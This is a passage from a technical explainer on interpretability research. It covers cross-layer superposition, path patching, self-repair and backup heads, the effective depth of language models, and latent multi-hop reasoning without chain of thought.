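Their calculation for several layers turned out to be wrong, because the errors grew too fast from one layer to the next. Linsefors and Bushnaq published a corrected construction in June 2025, in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. If the large network has $D$ neurons per layer, each small circuit has $d$, and at most $z$ circuits are active at once, the number of circuits that fit is, up to logarithmic factors,

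$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}.$$

With $D = 10{,}000$, $d = 10$ and $z = 10$, this gives about 10,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 if each circuit had its own neurons. The number of features that a layer can store grows exponentially with $D$, so computing with features takes many more neurons than storing them.

The largest errors first appear in layer 2. Active circuits leak into inactive ones, and the next layer feeds this leakage back as noise. This can't happen in a toy model with a single computing layer, so we can learn little about deep networks from experiments on such models. The construction also gives each layer of a circuit its own layer of the large network and has no residual stream, so it doesn't show what a network gains or loses by spreading a step over several layers. Shi and colleagues found no published capacity bound for that case. Existing bounds count the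 dimensions at one place in the network, so they don't apply to a feature spread over several layers.

Training can produce computation in superposition, at least with the right loss. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Shi and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a simple nonlinear function to each of 100 inputs. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all of them. They report that each input then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped process 10 to 12 inputs. However, this network had only one hidden layer.

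### Cutting one path

In a *multi-step circuit*, a later layer reads an intermediate feature that an earlier layer wrote and computes a different feature from it. The Estonia feature in GPT-2 small may be an example, since it seems to combine two earlier features. A multi-step circuit can look much like cross-layer superposition, because in both cases the two layers are active on the same text and ablating either one removes the result.

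To tell them apart, researchers can cut only the path from layer 10's output to layer 11's input. Layer 11 then computes $f_{11}(h)$ instead of $f_{11}(h + f_{10}(h))$, while all later layers still receive layer 10's output. The table shows the strength of a feature F in three cases, again with a threshold of 0.8. In the second case, layer 10 writes F weakly and layer 11 amplifies it.

| | Joint computation | Amplification | Multi-step circuit |
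|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 writes | 0.6 of F | 0.6 of F | another feature, G |
| Layer 11 writes | 0.4 of F, without reading layer 10 | 0.4 of F, because it reads F | 1.0 of F, because it reads G |
| F in the intact model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| F with layer 10 ablated | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| F with only the path cut | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Ablating layer 10 pushes F below the threshold every time. Cutting the path leaves the behaviour intact only when the layers work in parallel.

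The technique for this is *path patching*. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives each component that reads an output its own copy of that output, then replaces just one copy with the value from a different text. A similar problem is that ordinary patching gives the same result whether a component acts only through a later one or acts directly while the later one adjusts the signal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends path patching to distinguish these two cases.

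The cut has to remove every route by which the earlier layer's output can reach the later one. For example, layer 11's attention can read layer 10's output and pass it on to layer 11's MLP, and there are many more routes between layers 10 and 15. Removing a vector also changes the normalisation, which could weaken layer 11's output even if layer 11 never used the vector.

If the behaviour does break, F could have been either amplified or computed in steps. Comparing the directions in which the layers write helps distinguish these cases, because an amplifying layer adds to the existing direction, while a layer that computes something new usually writes in a different one. But a layer can copy an unchanged feature to a new direction, so one should also check whether the two vectors respond to the same inputs.

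### Evidence from language models

Much of the evidence is indirect. Lindsey and colleagues found that many crosscoder features build up gradually over the layers of an 18-layer model. This fits cross-layer superposition, but they point out that a feature made at one layer and amplified at the next would look the same. The evidence is weaker still because *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical crosscoder feature's activation depends on only about two layers, even when its weights are spread over many.

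*What is the functional role of SAE errors* studied the part of the residual stream that SAEs fail to reconstruct in Gemma 2 2B. Removing this part destroyed the model's performance on a subject–verb agreement task, and adding back a small group of SAE features in the middle-to-late layers fully recovered it. The paper suggests that the unreconstructed part holds features that several layers are still building. The authors tried to test this with a crosscoder but did not get past training it, so the idea remains untested.

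Retrieving a fact also seems to take several layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for a minimal set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer "German", and fed the other layers activations for a different person. For most facts the set had more than one layer, and the layers were often not adjacent. They describe this as a multi-step process. However, their method passes each chosen layer's output to the next one. If the set is layers 4 and 8, layer 8 may depend on what layer 4 wrote, or each may add part of the answer separately. Distinguishing these possibilities would require cutting the path between the two layers.

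Two studies have effectively made that cut for whole layers. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) ran neighbouring layers in parallel, so that none could use the others' output. Long stretches of layers could run this way in consecutive pairs with only a slight increase in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Running layers 17 to 27 of a 32-layer model all at once raised perplexity by 3.1 points. Much of what neighbouring layers do therefore doesn't depend on their order. But layers that work on unrelated features can also run in parallel, so this result doesn't show that neighbouring layers build the same features.

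Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured the dependence itself. For neighbouring layers $i$ and $j$, with $f$ now standing for a whole layer's update, they computed

$$\delta_{ij} = f_j\big(h + f_i(h)\big) - f_j(h),$$

the change in the later layer's update that the earlier layer causes. If the layers are independent, it is zero. In seven trained models with 16 to 32 layers, the length of $\delta_{ij}$ was on average 0.52 to 0.80 times the length of the later layer's update. Early in training or before it, the ratio was 0.30 to 0.43. It isn't a share of the update, since it can exceed 1, but it is far from zero, and it grew during training in every model. Subtracting $\delta_{ij}$ from the stream also raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length.

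The interventions are nearly the same, although the conclusion looks like the opposite. Subtracting $\delta_{ij}$ leaves $h + f_i(h) + f_j(h)$, which is what two layers running in parallel would produce. The damage from this can be small and still exceed the damage from a random change. Together, the results rule out the simplest parallel picture, in which neighbouring layers do not use each other's output, but they do not show whether a particular feature is computed in parallel. Layer 11 may depend on layer 10 for a hundred features and still compute another in parallel with it.

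Bushnaq would be most convinced by a circuit in a real network whose variables or operations cannot be assigned to any single MLP. Finding a combination of neurons from several layers that reads out a feature would not be enough, because the model may not use that feature. Shi and colleagues note that even suitable random MLPs make the AND of every pair of inputs readable. The path-cutting test would be stronger evidence, but nobody appears to have published such a test for a single feature spread over several layers of a language model. The test could also give a false positive, because if other components can replace what the cut removed, the behaviour will survive even though layer 11 normally depends on layer 10.

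## Redundant paths and self-repair

Redundant paths can hide a component's role in ablation experiments. Sometimes two paths are both active and either alone is enough to produce the same result. In other cases, a later component contributes little until an earlier one fails, then makes up for part of the loss. Compensation by later components is called *self-repair*.

### An OR gate

Suppose components A and B both detect the same fact, and a later layer raises the answer's logit by 1 if at least one of them is active. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 for an active component and 0 for an inactive one, the output is

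$$y = a + b - ab.$$

On a text where both are active, $y = 1$. Removing A leaves $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$, and removing B also leaves 1, but removing both leaves 0. The gradient does not reveal this joint effect, because $\partial y/\partial a = 1 - b$, which is zero as long as B is active. Some gradient attribution methods average the gradient over a range from both components off to both on, which here gives 1/2.

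The *Shapley value* of a component is the average effect of removing it, over all possible orders of removing the components. Removing either A or B first has no effect, and removing the other one next has an effect of 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Calculating the values exactly requires running the model with every possible subset of components removed, which takes about a million runs for 20 components.

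| Method | A | B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one component | 0 | 0 | Neither matters |
| Gradient in the intact model | 0 | 0 | Neither matters |
| Remove both | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair | The pair is necessary |
| Remove both, then restore one | 1 | 1 | Either one is sufficient |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | They share the credit equally |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) states that interventions that corrupt parts of an intact run can recover every input of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, and that the reverse holds for interventions that restore parts of a corrupted run.

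All the ablation results stay the same if B is a dormant backup that writes 1 only when A writes nothing. B's Shapley value is still 1/2, although B contributed nothing on this text. Shapley values describe what the components can do across all possible removals. Finding out what they did in the intact model also requires looking at what each one wrote.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) reported the first well-documented case of self-repair, in GPT-2 small. It studied *indirect object identification*, a task in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads, including three "name mover" heads that attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

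To check for copies they had missed, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing the heads' outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The gap between the logits of the two names fell by only 5%. Other heads now raised the right name's logit directly, and the researchers called the eight strongest *backup name mover heads*. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers. The other four varied more, and two attended to both names equally and copied both.

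A circuit without the backups can reproduce the intact model's answers and still respond differently to damage. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a *completeness* test, which removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$ and compares the results:

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|,$$

where $F$ is the average logit gap between the names. Their circuit, with the backups included, did well when $K$ was random or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original gap of 3.56. Even this carefully studied circuit in a 12-layer model left out some of what the model can fall back on.

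### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that dropout is not required by finding similar compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without it.

In one experiment, researchers gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at a time, replacing it with the output from a different prompt. They compared the component's *direct effect* with its *total effect*. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the component is ablated and all later layers are recomputed. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct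 effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the component's output.

In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation by another attention layer is called the "Hydra effect". Late MLPs, which lower the logit of the leading token in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them shifted with depth. When the ablation was at layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs lowering the logit less, and no other component took over the attention layer's function.

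### Repair of single heads

Whole layers are large targets, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text from training data. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

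Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved when the head was removed. A single mechanism therefore seemed unlikely to explain self-repair.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ proportional to its norm. If an ablation changes the scale to $S'$ and nothing else reacts, then

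$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream shortens the stream, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and normalisation scales up everything that remains. If the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$, even though the other components' outputs are unchanged. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this figure as rough because the share is unstable when the direct effect is small.

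Another part of self-repair comes from *erasure*. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair in the last MLP. In Llama 7B, on over 40% of the tokens where one head mattered most, the strongest such neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons differ between texts, so a list made on one prompt won't predict which ones respond on another.

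Some attention heads do something similar. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that finds a token the model is about to repeat and lowers its logit. In "All's fair in love and", it lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. When the name movers stop predicting "Mary", this head and a similar one suppress it less. Together the two heads explained 39% of the self-repair in the name task. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers are gone.

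### Finding backups in newer work

A dormant backup is hard to find because measuring it alone in the intact model can't distinguish it from an irrelevant component. Testing all combinations takes a lot of compute, since the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 has 1,188 attention heads and MLPs, which form about 705,000 pairs and 279 million triples. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search by starting from a known set of primary components. It ablates every other component twice, once with the primary set present and once with it removed, and ranks components by how much their effect grows when the set is removed. In the OR gate, B's effect grows from 0 to 1 when A is removed, while an irrelevant component's effect stays at 0.

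On GPT-2's name task, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. Removing the name movers raised the backups' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each group alone.

Gong and colleagues also removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them hurt task performance by a similar amount. This did not reveal the backups, which suggests that the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model. It compared ablating a block with controls that disturbed the network as strongly but were unrelated to what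 the block computed, and found that compensation depends on the block's content.

The evidence from other language models is positive but less detailed. Gong and colleagues used their ranking to complete circuits of induction heads in eight models from six families. The heads it selected did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five. In tests on several GPT-2 circuits, the ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the primary set in advance, which a researcher tracing an unfamiliar computation doesn't have.

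*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides repair into weakened suppression, stronger contributions from other components, and normalisation. With ten heads ablated in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, repair totalled 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from stronger contributions. With 20 or more heads ablated, these contributions were at least twice as large as the effect of weakened suppression, so repair depended more on real backups in larger ablations.

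Not every circuit has an obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for the concept of animacy and ran the same discovery method on what remained. No strong, compact backup appeared. The method looks for small circuits, so it could have missed a backup spread over many weak connections.

### Is self-repair a side effect of ablation?

Ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, so training did not prepare the model for it. Rushing and Nanda suspect that many cases of apparent self-repair are by-products of this. The clearest example is the normalisation effect, which depends on the ablation method. Setting a head's output to zero can change the residual stream's norm so much that the correct token's logit rises, even though the head had been supporting that token. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding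 the normalisation scale fixed, or patching single paths. However, when Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, the backup heads in GPT-2 stood out more clearly, so normalisation did not create that signal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a different objection. They argue that nothing switches on after an ablation, because the components that seem to compensate were already reacting to the ablated one in the intact model. They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their signal in steps. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between its values for the true and false versions of the statement, and at $\lambda = -1$ it takes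 the value for the opposite version. A later unit $r$ then contributes

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit contributes more as the original signal weakens, and they call it a *counterweight*. The contribution of a backup that waits for a failure should instead stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined.

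This is good evidence against a switch, at least for one task with a one-word answer, but weaker evidence against backups. A backup that writes $1 - a$, filling in whatever A leaves out, also produces a straight line with a negative slope. Seven heads in GPT-2's name circuit fit the law and count as counterweights, but by this definition a counterweight may support the right answer in the intact model. The backup heads measured by Gong and colleagues, taken as a group, did support it there. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether to call this behavior backup than about how the heads behave.

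Compensation also occurs without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between their outputs. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, and reducing it made the next layer oppose it less. An ablation in these models will therefore weaken some opposition that was already there. This can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show the pattern.

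It remains unclear why training produces real backups. Rushing and Nanda discuss the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which each layer updates a draft prediction in the residual stream in a way that tends to reduce the remaining error. If one head fails to copy a name, a later head can still copy it. Backup heads also copy names when given the name movers' input, which supports the hypothesis. However, induction heads did not seem to be repaired, though Rushing and Nanda describe that observation as anecdotal.

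### When a component counts as necessary

Researchers often call a component necessary for a task if ablating it harms performance. Self-repair can hide an important component from this test. The test can also err in the other direction, because a component that every task needs will look necessary for each one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how common such components are in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, the name task and science questions.

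For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used a gradient attribution method to select the top 10% of attention heads and MLPs. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples. These circuits were consistent, covering a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single example. For most tasks, ablating the circuit also did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and composition, so by the usual standard these circuits were necessary.

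The circuits were not specific to their tasks, however. Li and Subramani found that the loss of accuracy on a task after ablating its own circuit differed by only 0.7 percentage points from the average loss after ablating the other five tasks' circuits. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the first token of the text.

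Circuits made of individual MLP neurons had the opposite problem. They were specific to their task, since ablating a task's own neurons lowered performance by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's, but they covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a typical example. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, SAE features gave similar results. Component circuits also depended on the attribution method. Circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than circuits that one method found for two different tasks (0.56), where overlap is the number of shared components divided by the total number in either circuit or both.

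Showing that a component is necessary for a task therefore requires two more measurements: how much the same ablation harms unrelated tasks, and whether the component's effect changes when its likely backups are also removed. In the OR gate, removing A changes nothing while B is present, but eliminates the whole output once B is gone.

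## How many dependent steps deep models take

A 100-layer model could compute one long chain of dependent steps, or run many short chains in parallel and add their results. Short chains are easier to trace, even in a very deep network, because there are fewer steps to get wrong. Experiments on whole layers mostly suggest that models use short chains. But tests with multi-step questions show that models do build on their own intermediate results, and the newest models do so over more steps than older ones.

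### Deleting and swapping layers

Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from image networks and found that performance fell only slightly, so they described a residual network as an ensemble of many shallow ones. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found similar robustness in language models. When single layers were deleted or neighbouring ones swapped, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. They were sensitive mainly to changes in the first and last layers.

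Swapping two layers directly tests whether their order matters. If layer 31 depended on what layer 30 had just computed, running layer 31 first would break the computation. Lad and colleagues divide the network into four *stages of inference*. The first layers combine tokens into words and names, and the next ones build features of the text. Later layers push the prediction towards likely tokens, and the last few sharpen the result. If layers within a stage are largely interchangeable, the order of the stages matters much more than the order of the layers within them.

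Gromov and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but the model did worse at mathematics. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that mathematics was the notable exception in every such study they reviewed. We would expect this if recalling a fact takes few steps and solving a problem takes more. Self-repair can also make a deleted layer look less important than it is.

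### The second half of the network

Csordás and colleagues therefore worked mostly with mathematics. Their main experiments used the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They ran each problem twice, skipping one layer the second time, and measured how much this changed what every later layer added to the residual stream. If layer $\ell$ adds $u_\ell$ in the normal run and $\bar u_\ell$ in the other, the change is

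$$\frac{\|u_\ell - \bar u_\ell\|_2}{\|u_\ell\|_2}.$$

They took the maximum over all tokens and problems instead of the average, in case the model needs some late layers only rarely.

Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half changed it much less but hurt the prediction about as much. The late layers therefore seem to improve the prediction largely independently of one another. When the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. The second half thus seems to compute little that the model reuses for later tokens.

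Other measurements changed at about the same depth, around the middle of the network. Each layer's contribution became smaller relative to the residual stream, and layers began to strengthen what was already in the stream instead of partly erasing it. The logit lens predictions also began to match the final prediction more closely.

To find out whether harder problems use more layers, Csordás and colleagues computed a *depth score*,

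$$d = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} e_\ell},$$

where $e_\ell$ measures how much skipping layer $\ell$ affects later tokens. The score rises if the model relies more on late layers. It stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across questions that required different numbers of facts, with 20 examples at each level. In an arithmetic example, the numbers needed for later steps mattered up to the same depth as the numbers needed for the first. A step-by-step calculation should have used them later.

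The last experiment compared a small and a large model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B. For every pair of layers, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the large model's residual stream from the small model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the large model appears to spread the same kind of computation over more layers.

Later work has largely confirmed this. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers and that their effective depth hardly varies between tasks. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports similar results for protein models. At 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on later layers.

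*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) considers three explanations of what depth does. Layers could build increasingly abstract features, take small steps along a smooth path, or make many similar estimates whose errors average out. The paper concludes that most layers do not build increasingly abstract features, and it favours the averaging explanation. If $L$ layers make independent estimates, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of those estimates has variance $\sigma^2/L$. This matches the finding that a model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its depth.

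Other evidence suggests that the number of layers a model uses varies with the input. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that early layers mostly predict common words, which later layers replace with words that fit the context. When an answer had several tokens, the first token needed more layers than the rest. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested whether models could work out how two people in a family story were related. The longer the chain of relations, the more layers the models used to combine information from different tokens.

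### Answering in two hops

A *two-hop* question depends on a fact that it does not state. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) found that models identified Lennon in early layers and only then reached the answer, in later layers, which makes this a real chain of two dependent steps.

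It also suggests why models fail. If the first step finishes late, the remaining layers may not hold the fact needed for the second step. To test this, the researchers copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. For up to 66% of the questions a model had answered wrongly, at least one such copy led to the right answer. They tried many combinations of layers for each question, so some successes may be due to chance.

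A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. For example, a model asked where the Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer by associating the actress with the United States. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. When the best models could recall each fact separately, they combined the two about 80% of the time if the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time if it was a year. Models did much better when they could write out their reasoning.

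*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models invented facts to avoid shortcuts. The models failed to combine two invented facts that they had learned separately, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. So to combine two facts, a model must know both, and its first step must produce a result in a form that the second step can use.

Interventions give the strongest evidence of intermediate steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a two-step chain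 and a shortcut at the same time.

In another experiment, the model had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet. Features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made it write a line with a different ending. An intermediate result thus affected words several tokens later, although the chain of dependent steps within any one token's layers may have been short.

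### How many hops current models manage

Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on longer chains of facts they already knew. In one kind of question, the models had to name the element whose atomic number equals a person's age at death. They had to answer immediately, without written reasoning (*chain of thought*, or CoT).

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
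|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models tested were at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

The Claude and Gemini results used *filler tokens*, here the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 18% on three hops. Filler tokens give the model more positions to work at in parallel, which may give it more chances to finish the first hop early enough for the second. They do not allow a longer chain of dependent steps in an ordinary transformer, because a layer at any position can use only what earlier layers computed.

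OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, it scored 100% on a task with chains of up to ten lookups, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. But ten lookups don't have to take ten dependent steps. Suppose the prompt contains all the links, such as A to B and B to C. One round of attention could combine neighbouring links into longer ones, such as A to C, and the next could combine those into links such as A to E. Each round doubles the number of lookups a link covers, so four rounds are enough for ten lookups.

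Facts stored in the model's weights are harder to combine in this way, because the intermediate answers do not appear in the prompt. Rohan Subramani tested such questions in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*. In one, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade as the last capital downstream on the Danube, and to 20% when it also identified the Danube only as the river that flows through Einstein's birthplace.

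Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. The test had only 24 prompts, and the hop counts are approximate. Redwood Research also cautions in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that tests of this kind give a lower bound, because having to answer immediately may be unusual for a model trained to reason in writing.

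One possible cause of the improvement is that Astra reportedly uses *looped layers*, which run more than once for each token. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, which would address the problem that Biran and colleagues found. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to a more capable model. The company's study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that both lower perplexity in the base model and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps. The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

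Depth limits how many hops a model can learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on questions with two, three and four hops. The layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the training data needed grew exponentially. Large models probably have more than enough layers, though. Subramani estimates that the longest possible chain in Astra is at most about twice as long as in GPT-4, which rarely managed even two hops.

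Training can increase the number of dependent steps a model takes with the same layers. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) gave models a graph with several branches leading out from one node. Given the end of a branch, the models had to name its first node, which meant following the branch back one edge at a time. Models trained only on the final answer managed few steps. Those also trained to predict each intermediate node managed several times as many, without writing any of the nodes down.

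### Why an average can hide a long chain

The flat depth scores and the multi-hop results are compatible, because a chain of dependent steps can barely change the depth score. Suppose that skipping a layer in an 80-layer model has an effect of 1 for each of the first 40 layers and 0.1 for each of the last 40. The depth score is then 24.1. If a hard problem adds a ten-step chain that raises the effect from 0.1 to 0.2 in ten layers spread evenly over the second half, the score rises to 24.9. With 20 examples per level, a difference of less than one layer would be easy to miss.

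Taking the maximum over tokens, as Csordás and colleagues did for individual layers, helps when long chains are rare, but not when the intermediate result is a short vector. If layer 60 adds a vector of length 10, and only a component of length 1 depends on layer 50, skipping layer 50 changes layer 60's output by 10%, which looks like a weak dependence even if the answer depends entirely on this component. The linear maps between models have the same problem, since their error is relative to the length of the whole vector.

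The choice of text also matters. If the text includes a worked solution, the model can read the intermediate results instead of computing them internally. And if the model can't solve a problem in one pass, its activations won't contain the chain of steps that a solution would need.

Csordás and colleagues also found evidence that transformers don't inherently use a fixed depth. Small models trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger in a model that reuses the same weights at different depths. Fine-tuning a Llama model on such problems mostly did not produce this effect.

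Researchers can't use layer-wide averages to decide where to stop tracing, because the hard question they are studying may need ten steps even if most of the model's predictions need only a few.

### Altered residual connections

Most tracing methods assume that whatever a layer writes stays in the residual stream, unchanged, for every later layer to read. *Hyper-connections*, which DeepSeek V4 uses, break this assumption. They replace the single stream with $n$ parallel ones and mix these at every layer. If $H_\ell$ is a matrix with one stream per row,

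$$H_{\ell+1} = B_\ell H_\ell + c_\ell\, f_\ell\big(a_\ell^{\top} H_\ell\big).$$

The weights $a_\ell$ determine what the layer reads, $c_\ell$ how it distributes its output over the streams, and $B_\ell$ how the streams mix. What layer 3 wrote then reaches layer 40 multiplied by

$$a_{40}^{\top} B_{39} B_{38} \cdots B_4\, c_3.$$

In an ordinary transformer this factor is 1. Here it can be close to zero even if no layer has written anything to cancel the feature. If the mixing weights depend on the input, the factor differs from token to token. Researchers can record the weights for one prompt and freeze them, as they do with attention patterns, but then they miss any feature that acts by changing the weights.

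Kimi K3's attention over earlier layers has the same problem, and it also changes how features fade. A late layer can give a large weight to the summary of an early group of layers, so a feature may be weak at layer 50 and strong again at layer 80. Someone tracing the feature layer by layer could lose it in between.

Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, trained language models with up to 128 layers that kept improving with depth. Every eight layers, the models normalised the residual stream and added the output of an earlier block to it again. The very deep models did not train properly without this step, so other very deep networks may need something similar.

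*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) changes what attention can read. In a standard transformer, attention at layer 20 reads vectors that layer 20 computed from the residual stream at earlier tokens. In this design, it can also read what other layers and earlier loops stored. One version restarts each loop from the token's embedding, so information passes between loops only through attention to earlier tokens. A method that follows only the residual stream would miss all of that information.

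### Looped layers

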